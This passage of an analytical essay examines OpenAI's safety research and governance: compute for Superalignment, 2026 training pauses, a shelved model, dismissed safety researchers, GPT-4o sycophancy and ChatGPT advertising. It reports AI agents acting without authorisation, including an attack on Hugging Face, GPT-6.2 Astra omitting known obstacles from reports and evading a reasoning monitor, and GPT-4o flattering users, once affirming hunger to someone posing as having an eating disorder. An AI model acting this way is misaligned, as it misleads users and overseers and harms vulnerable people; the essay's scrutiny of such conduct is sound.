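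Publishing small studies can also help. OpenAI's *Hello World* introduces the company's blog for alignment researchers, which publishes work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published", including sketches and unfinished ideas. With this option, modest or disappointing results are less likely to go unpublished because nobody had time to write a full paper. The blog won't do much for results that managers don't want released.

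### What other researchers think of company research

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). They mainly examined why the field does so few studies with human participants, but several interviewees also questioned the rigour or neutrality of industry research. A policy manager at a nonprofit said companies had "business incentives to give impression that the models they are producing are extremely robust". The manager also thought it was a problem that people trust the companies' results because the companies employ the best scientists.

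An academic who worked on governance thought companies should become "more academic" to make their research rigorous. A student in a technical field said some safety researchers were prejudiced against universities, believing that little good work had come from them. Others valued the companies' talent and their data on real-world use.

These opinions are evidence that company papers have this reputation, but not that the papers are wrong. Bo and colleagues did not ask anyone to check a set of company papers. Only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry, and about 71% of those surveyed worked in universities, which compete with companies for staff and attention.

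The study is more informative about why companies and universities neglect harms to users. Researchers in every discipline wanted to do more research with people than they did, and they ranked lack of time and money as the biggest obstacles. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Another lost the grant for a planned experiment on how people interact with AI, which would have cost about $300,000. Interviewees outside universities also mentioned the lack of formal ethics review, which protects people who take part in experiments.

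Frontier developers could afford the $300,000 and set up an ethics committee, so they have less excuse than a doctoral student for not doing these studies. But their researchers may still prefer an automated test that they can finish within a month. Bo and colleagues suggest that journals and conferences require authors to disclose conflicts of interest. Readers would then know who paid for a study, but disclosure wouldn't get more of the expensive studies done.

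### Trade secrets and security secrets

Some AI research is dangerous to publish. A paper might include a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, or a working attack on software that millions of people use. Computer security researchers have long handled this problem by telling the affected company privately, giving it time to repair the flaw, and then publishing. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software, normally allows 90 days.

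Temporarily withholding the exact method for exploiting a weakness protects the public, and the researcher can still report that the weakness exists and how serious it is. A commercial secret has no natural end date, because a rival might still benefit from it next year. If an embarrassing comparison between two models contains nothing an attacker could use, a company can't justify withholding it on security grounds.

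Competitive and safety motives for withholding research often overlap. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training method and other details, citing both competition and safety. Both reasons could be true, since a training method that helps a rival may also help someone build a dangerous model. But outsiders could not tell how much each reason counted, or whether OpenAI would have published the details if only one had applied.

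A company could make such claims easier to believe by having someone outside the product and communications teams approve each security exception and set a date for reviewing it. It could also publish how many papers it delayed or blocked for each reason, so that readers would know how much research was missing without learning the secrets.

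## OpenAI: research budget, halted work and dissent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI gave the project four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured, an unusually specific commitment to safety research. Within a year both leaders had left and OpenAI had broken up the team.

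The company has since paused training twice and shelved a major model over safety concerns. It has also fired safety researchers, who say they were punished for prioritizing safety. OpenAI therefore offers more evidence than most developers about what happens when safety work conflicts with other plans.

### A fifth of the computing power

The Superalignment team needed a lot of computing power because its experiments involved training large models repeatedly. For its first major paper, published in December 2023, the team used a small model to supervise a large one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. A model about as capable as GPT-2, which was released in 2019, labelled the answers to a set of questions, often incorrectly. The researchers then trained GPT-4 on those labels to see whether it would copy the mistakes or do better than its supervisor.

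They measured the improvement as (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*), where *W* is the small model's accuracy, *S* is the large model's accuracy after training on the small model's labels, and *C* is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If these were 60%, 84% and 90%, the large model would have recovered 24 of the 30 missing points, or 80%. The team's best method recovered nearly that much on a range of language tasks. Ordinary training recovered far less on predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to how companies train their products.

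In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the computing power. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. They also said that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the July 2023 capacity in each of the four years, a twentieth of it in each, or very little until the last year.

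Even on the most generous of these readings, safety research would have received a shrinking share of OpenAI's computing power, because the company had promised a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023 and its capacity grew afterwards. OpenAI reported computing capacity of about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure, 0.04 gigawatts, was about 7% of its capacity in 2024 and 2% in 2025. These percentages are rough, since the computing power OpenAI had "secured" by July 2023 may have included chips it had ordered but not received.

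OpenAI's account of who would get the computing power also changed. In July 2024 five US senators asked, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, whether the company would honour its promise. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied on X that OpenAI would devote at least 20% of its computing power to safety efforts "across the entire company". That could include pre-launch tests and filters that block harmful requests, which OpenAI needs anyway to sell its products. OpenAI could therefore meet the broader target without funding any of the long-term research it had announced in 2023.

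### Leike's reasons and OpenAI's answer

Leike resigned in May 2024, just after Sutskever announced his departure. He wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. According to Fortune (2024), he accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". He also said his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports what Kahn's anonymous sources said. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, so he had some interest in making OpenAI look bad. But he made the claim under his own name, and Altman did not dispute it.

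Altman answered that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In a longer post, he and Greg Brockman, the company's president, defended its safety record and wrote that delaying releases for safety work would be acceptable. OpenAI did not face a public test of that position until 2026.

On 28 May the board created a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of the four directors leading it, so he would help judge the safety of products he also wanted to release. That September OpenAI reorganised the committee without him and gave it the authority to delay a release. The OpenAI Foundation lists Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, as the committee's chair and has added Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) explains that the company's directors must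 also set aside shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety matters.

These changes dealt with who makes decisions about safety, but they did not give the researchers the budget that Leike said his team had lacked.

### After Superalignment

OpenAI moved the remaining members of Superalignment into its other research teams. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over the alignment work but left for Anthropic in August 2024. In October OpenAI disbanded AGI Readiness, a group under Miles Brundage that advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. OpenAI had created a Mission Alignment team that September, but disbanded it in February 2026 and reassigned its members.

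OpenAI still employed people to do this kind of work in late 2026. They included Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, and researchers on safety and alignment. OpenAI dismissed three of these researchers that autumn, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* describes their jobs. It is hard to tell whether the 2026 teams were directly connected to Superalignment, and impossible to tell from job titles how many chips each team could use.

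Safety researchers who are spread around a company and work beside the people training a model may notice problems sooner and get them fixed more easily. But a separate team with a promised budget can complain when it doesn't receive the money or the chips, as Leike did. When safety staff belong to several larger teams, managers can reduce their resources a little at a time, and no one person is in a position to add up the losses.

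### Two pauses and a shelved model

In the summer and autumn of 2026 OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in which its AI agents had acted without authorisation, including the attack on Hugging Face. The company responded by stopping some of its most important work.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results, and they rely on it to train agents for long tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's own account, *Path to Astra*. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety.

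The second pause began after another incident on 20 September. It covered training and internal use of the company's most capable models and lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI tightened its security and cut off the models' internet access before resuming on 1 October.

During that pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model planned for October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns, and Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which customers want, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The company was also dissatisfied with how the model described its work to users, according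 to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

| Decision | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| August pause | Reinforcement learning for upcoming products; the largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the large run | The launch of GPT-6 Astra, which began on 3 September |
| September pause | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Sales of existing models; the annual developer conference on 29 September |
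| GPT-6.1 Astra | The release planned for October | For good; OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI was late to disclose that its second pause had ended. It had said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident of its additional safeguards, but it did not disclose the 1 October restart until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of October, when training had been running again for a month, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to keep the company's "model pause" in place until independent oversight existed.

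### What stopping cost

The cost of the pauses is hard to estimate. Eleven days is about 3% of a year, and OpenAI may have used some of the idle chips for other work. Shelving GPT-6.1 probably cost more. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for business customers during the fifty days between the announcement about GPT-6.1 and the launch of GPT-6.2. It had also spent money developing GPT-6.1, though some of that work presumably went into its successor.

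OpenAI's investors continued to back it. In November Bloomberg reported that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its stock market listing until 2027. In late September it had reportedly been seeking about $1.4 trillion. The pauses could have helped lower the valuation, but so could the incidents themselves, a change in the market or ordinary bargaining.

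These setbacks were real but small for a company of OpenAI's size. The case shows that OpenAI will accept a delay of weeks, but it shows little about whether the company would wait a year or give up a profitable product if a safety finding required it.

### Test results or public pressure

The GPT-6.1 decision is good evidence that safety findings can stop a product at OpenAI. Internal tests found a problem, researchers raised it, and the company withheld a model it could have sold, before that model had harmed any customer. Earlier in the year, it had also restricted access to another model after its staff noticed failures, as it reported in July.

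But OpenAI made the decision about GPT-6.1 after two months of embarrassing disclosures and a day before Brockman was due at the White House to discuss AI safety. That week, releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions would have been commercially as well as morally reckless. If the model had then caused another incident, reporters and lawyers would have found the test results.

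OpenAI's earlier conduct gives some reason to think that the timing mattered. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some staff and outside testers had only days to assess the company's new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and was confident in its methods. The shorter tests suggest that the company was less willing to let safety work delay a launch before the incidents than after them, though they don't prove that it ignored bad results.

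The two explanations are compatible. The tests gave OpenAI a reason to stop, and the incidents probably made its leaders more willing to act on it. In a year without such incidents, the same results might have led to a warning in the system card and a launch on schedule. Outsiders can't tell where Jain's "extremely high bar" is or whether it has moved, so the next decision would be easier to interpret if OpenAI announced in advance which results would block a release.

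### The model that replaced it

Test results for GPT-6.2 Astra partly show whether OpenAI fixed the problems that had worried it. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. For instance, an agent might tell a programmer that the code is finished without mentioning that it could not run half of the tests.

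One of OpenAI's two stated reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 was that the model communicated poorly about its work, so it is awkward that GPT-6.2 did worse than GPT-6, the model already on sale, on something so similar. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1, since the quoted comparison is with GPT-6. OpenAI may also have decided that a modest decline here was tolerable once the model stayed within its instructions. That would be defensible, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the result, but it means that OpenAI did not require GPT-6.2 to match GPT-6 in every respect.

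The system card also says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. Both findings are reasons to put less trust in the reassuring results.

Some employees remained worried after the launch. On 24 November Axios published a report based on more than two dozen sources, some of whom thought that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had become too hard to control. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the options under discussion included keeping future models inside the companies and halting the training of more advanced ones. Two days before the Axios report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly called for a limit on the most powerful systems. Neither company had announced a general halt.

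Employees also told Axios they feared that leaders would put profit before safety, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company that month, alleging a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The allegation is unproven, but the lawsuit may eventually bring out internal documents that show how the company made these decisions.

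### Equity in exchange for silence

Former employees can usually speak more freely about a company than current ones, but until May 2024 OpenAI discouraged departing employees from doing so by putting their equity at risk. Kelsey Piper revealed the practice in Vox days after Leike resigned.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. Once units had "vested", they were supposed to belong to the employee. But OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed, and it could cancel their vested units if they didn't sign within 60 days. OpenAI had further leverage over former staff because it controlled who could take part in the occasional sales at which employees turned their units into cash.

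Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign the agreement not to criticize the company. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly and was willing to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people could afford to do that, and the threat of losing equity could work even if OpenAI never cancelled any. Because signatories couldn't mention the agreement, outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had promised not to voice them.

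Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that the clause allowing this embarrassed him and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents from April 2023 that contained such provisions and bore Altman's signature. He may not have read them closely before signing, but the policy still benefited OpenAI for at least a year. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their units and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

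That change appears to have had some effect. Several former employees have since criticised the company openly, including David Robinson in his resignation essay. But former staff must still keep OpenAI's confidential information secret, and the company has a lot of say over what counts as confidential.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, and the four who were still there signed anonymously.

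They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws, which mostly protect people who report crimes, were inadequate because many dangerous things an AI company might do are legal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted companies to let employees discuss risks publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.

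The last request was more controversial. The signatories wanted companies not to retaliate against employees who made confidential information about risks public after other routes had failed. This would help someone whose managers were hiding a serious danger. But each employee would decide when the other routes had failed, and a company that had to accept every such decision could hardly keep secrets. The signatories partly anticipated this objection by asking for a trustworthy anonymous process to come first.

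Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was more sceptical, noting that the group had accused OpenAI of recklessness without giving many details. The criticism is fair, although the 13 signatories were complaining about confidentiality agreements that limited what they could say. Readers had to decide how much to trust the accusation without those details.

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline is less useful for reporting a company's leaders than for reporting other staff if the people who take the calls work for those leaders. The senators who wrote to OpenAI that July asked who received such reports. They also noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation, and asked whether it followed the same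 practices.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three had worked to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can read it for signs that a model plans to do something it shouldn't. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni had led a paper urging developers to protect this source of information. In the summer of 2026, AI company employees discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less. These designs might make models more capable but would give monitors less reasoning to read.

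Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni and others wrote a similar one inside OpenAI. Balesni says he shared his version with Greenblatt only after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and he had removed the company's secrets. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for outsiders reviewing the Hugging Face incident, including Greenblatt, and talked to him on both the company's own messaging system and Signal, an encrypted app.

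On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The security staff found that some of the Signal chats were set to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI called the three researchers into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

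The researchers describe different explanations for their dismissals. Korbak says OpenAI told him he had breached its trust by dealing with a third party through unapproved channels. Wang says she was told she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats. All three researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies being the source for The Information.

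OpenAI published its answer on 9 October, and Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces it. The company's research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. They said OpenAI forgave good-faith mistakes and had never fired anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that staff weren't allowed to use Signal for this purpose, but that OpenAI had not fired the three only for using it.

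### Weighing the two accounts

OpenAI may well have evidence that it can't publish. A company investigating a leak has good reason not to describe the leaked information, and employers usually keep the details of dismissals private. Forbidding staff from discussing model designs on an app that deletes the conversation is also reasonable. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice", and they are if the worry is a stolen phone, but they also make it harder for an innocent person to prove what they didn't say.

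Even so, OpenAI's public explanation has gaps. Wang says she was fired for opening an executive's email, while the spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access. Perhaps OpenAI objected to what Wang did afterwards, but it hasn't said what that was. The company has referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, without describing any of it. The available evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI fired the three for leaking, for breaking rules about communication or for being troublesome.

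OpenAI had faced a similar accusation before. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that in April 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on it, over alleged leaks. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner says he had written a memo criticising the company's security, and that the supposed leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

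Two disputes of this kind aren't enough to show that OpenAI uses leak investigations to get rid of critics. Safety researchers work with outsiders more than most engineers do, so even a secrecy rule enforced fairly will catch more of them. Such a rule is still a problem for safety research because it makes a normal part of the job risky.

In the 2026 case, the information OpenAI wanted to protect was also what worried the researchers. A design that hides more of a model's reasoning is valuable to competitors because the model can do more thinking without writing it down, and it may be dangerous for the same reason. An employee can hardly ask an outside expert about the danger without coming close to revealing the secret. Anthropic's rules have the same difficulty. When Anthropic gave METR's staff access much like that of its own employees, it told those employees not to share model architectures.

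The dismissals may discourage other employees, whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is relaying private conversations and has a stake in the matter, so this is weak evidence of how common the fear is. OpenAI could measure it with an anonymous survey, as Boeing did, and publish the results.

After they were fired, the three researchers wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees. In the parts of the letter that drew most attention, they asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and to honour its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI agreed that the whole industry needed to commit to monitoring, and in November it signed contracts with four outside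 groups.

Korbak also wants companies to write clear rules for how employees may talk to auditors. The rules could name the approved channels, list the subjects that need permission and require that permission in writing. An employee accused of a leak could then point to the written permission, and the company could say which rule an employee had broken without revealing the secret.

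## GPT-4o and advertising: what users want

OpenAI's users also influence its safety work, mostly without knowing it, because the company trains its models partly on their reactions. In April 2025, this training helped produce a version of GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. It praised people too readily, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version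 on Monday.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, found that explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer account that followed on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). No outsider has checked the longer account. In it, OpenAI disclosed that some of its own testers had doubts before the launch, a detail it could easily have left out.

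### Why approval ratings reward flattery

A sycophantic AI model tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. Reinforcement learning can make a model sycophantic if the scores used to reward its answers favour agreement. OpenAI combines several scores, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

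Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest reply gets a main score of 0.8 and an approval score of 0.4, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the total is the main score plus *w* times the approval score, the flattering reply wins when 0.6 + 0.9*w* is greater than 0.8 + 0.4*w*, or when *w* is above 0.4. A modest change in the weight, such as from 0.3 to 0.5, can therefore switch training from favouring honesty to favouring flattery, even if nobody wanted that.

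OpenAI thinks something similar happened to GPT-4o. In its early assessment, several changes had each looked beneficial, but together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Users also press the thumbs-up button before they can know whether the advice was good. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant can approve the reply within seconds, but the business may take a year to fail. In experiments with about 1,600 people, published in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that flattering advice about a personal conflict left people more certain that they were right and less willing to make peace. Participants also rated the flattering replies more highly and were more eager to use the model again. A company that measures only satisfaction and return visits would conclude that the flattering model was better.

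### The launch and the testers' doubts

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests and a small trial in which some users got the new version. Both looked good. But the trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns. The update had trained the model to improve on similar measures, so a flattering model would be expected to do well in the trial.

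OpenAI's safety tests mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, explicitly discourages it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, mainly in its tone and style, but nobody formally raised sycophancy during that testing. Managers weighed these vague doubts against favourable numbers and launched because the trial users liked the model, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

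OpenAI also had researchers studying people's emotional reliance on chatbots, and had published work on it with the MIT Media Lab a month earlier. The company admitted that this research was not yet part of its process for approving launches. The researchers could choose the question, do the study and publish it, but their work didn't affect the decision to launch.

OpenAI then promised that problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty could block a launch, even if nobody could measure them precisely and the trial results were good. It added sycophancy tests to the approval process, planned an optional early trial for users willing to give detailed feedback, and said it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The first promise matters most because it lets a tester's judgement outweigh good trial results. OpenAI didn't say who would decide to block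 a launch or how strong the doubt would have to be. It seems to have taken such problems more seriously since then. One of its reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 was that the model communicated poorly.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. The company reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in its tests, but many users were furious. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, while others said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Altman agreed to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. A week later OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in response to complaints that it was too formal. Unlike before a launch in April, it now had tests for sycophancy, and it said they showed no increase.

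It is hard to tell from the protest whether keeping GPT-4o would have been good for the protesters. A person who had become dependent on a flattering chatbot and a novelist who liked its prose would both object to losing it. Both also had reason to resent the lack of notice. OpenAI could have learned something by asking heavy users how they were doing before and after it switched the model off.

In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. If that meant 0.1% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, about 800,000 people were affected. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, so the share among those who could was probably higher. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI removed the model anyway.

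By then OpenAI had other reasons to retire the model. Several families had sued the company, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides, and the company denied responsibility. Keeping the model would have pleased a small, loyal group of customers but added to the legal risk. The retirement is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would put users' long-term interests ahead of their wishes when doing so was expensive.

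### How many people depend on a chatbot

The study OpenAI published with the MIT Media Lab in March 2025 followed 981 people for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study. But participants chose how long to use it, so the study can't show whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used it more.

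In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The company wrote both the definition and the software that detected such conversations. Because the condition is so rare, if the detector wrongly flagged even one ordinary user in a thousand, about two-thirds of the people it counted would be false alarms. It could also miss people who hide their attachment or describe it in unexpected ways.

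OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests, six months after admitting that they didn't include it. The company reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the earlier GPT-5. These automated tests show that the model's replies changed, but finding out whether users are better off would require following real users for months. Such a study might also show that some of the company's most enthusiastic customers should use the product less.

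### Zoë Hitzig's argument against OpenAI's advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, four days before it retired GPT-4o. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked there for two years on pricing and early safety policies, resigned the day the tests began, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She explained why in an essay for The New York Times, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*.

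Hitzig did not think advertising was wrong in itself, since AI is expensive and ads can pay for free access. But people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no ulterior agenda. She worried that ads based on those conversations could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knows how to detect. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's rules but thought later ones might not, because the company was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

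Hitzig compared OpenAI with Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, then abandoned the votes and weakened the privacy protections as its advertising business grew. Facebook is a plausible precedent, but OpenAI won't necessarily follow it. She also cited reports that OpenAI was already trying to increase ChatGPT's daily users, probably by making the model more flattering.

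The GPT-4o episode complicates her argument because it happened ten months before ChatGPT carried any ads. A company's chatbot can become more flattering even when the company earns its money from subscriptions. But advertising does change how much OpenAI earns from extra use. A subscriber who chats for another hour uses more of OpenAI's computing power and pays nothing more, while a free user may see several more ads in that time. With ads, research that found harm from heavy use would threaten revenue more directly.

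Hitzig proposed funding free access through a surcharge on businesses that use AI to do work once done by employees, much as US telephone companies contribute to a fund for rural service. If OpenAI kept the ads, Hitzig suggested, a board including independent experts and users' representatives could have binding authority over how the company uses conversations. Or users could place their data in a cooperative like MIDATA in Switzerland, whose members decide case by case whether researchers may see their health records. The surcharge would do the most to reduce the incentive that advertising creates, but a company that imposed it alone might lose business customers to its rivals.

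### What has changed since the first ads

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published three weeks before the test, set out the company's limits on advertising. OpenAI would label ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. It would not sell users' data or show their conversations to advertisers, and it said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Only adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan would see ads, and no ads would appear near subjects such as health, mental health or politics.

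By the end of August, advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The number of advertisers who had run campaigns grew from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, to more than 100,000 by 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

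| | First test, February 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | United States | 89 |
| Position | Below answers | Also beside generated images |
| Health | No ads near health topics | No ads in conversations about a sensitive personal health condition; some approved US health advertisers |
| Basis for choosing ads | Current topic, past chats, past responses to ads | Also lists of email addresses and phone numbers that advertisers upload |

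OpenAI loosened its rule on health in April, when it wrote that medical, legal and financial advice was "no longer categorically blocked from ads by default", as Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* reports. In August the company still banned ads for legal services, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, allows licensed professionals in the US to advertise legal services.

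The news site 404 Media discovered the uploaded lists when it bought ads to test the system. The Insider summarises the findings in *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей*. An advertiser can aim ads at people on a list only if more than 25,000 of them match ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI says advertisers can't see which ones matched. Users who turn off personalisation still get ads based on the conversation they are having. Osmundson (2026) describes in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* how OpenAI's software interprets what a person wants over several messages. One conversation can therefore reveal a lot even without a profile.

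Some of the restrictions are sensible. OpenAI's November policy rules out ads in conversations that show grief, loneliness or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Advertisers presumably don't want to appear there either, so the rule serves both safety and business goals. It also means OpenAI earns no advertising money from those conversations, although the same person may see ads an hour later while looking for a recipe.

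There is little outside evidence on how well the rules work. Search Engine Journal reports that SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking software, tried about 50,000 shopping-related questions and got ads on 26% of them, and on 29% of those it classed as healthcare. These were commercial questions, not personal conversations about illness, so the results don't show that OpenAI broke its rules. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that four academic researchers created 91 simulated accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads. This is unsurprising because people can pay to avoid ads, but it means the risks Hitzig described fall mostly on people with less money.

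In March OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" in an update to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). It didn't publish the metrics, and the ads had been running for less than seven weeks. Trust is also a poor measure of whether answers have stayed independent. People can trust a slanted answer if they don't notice the slant, just as GPT-4o's trial users liked it despite its sycophancy.

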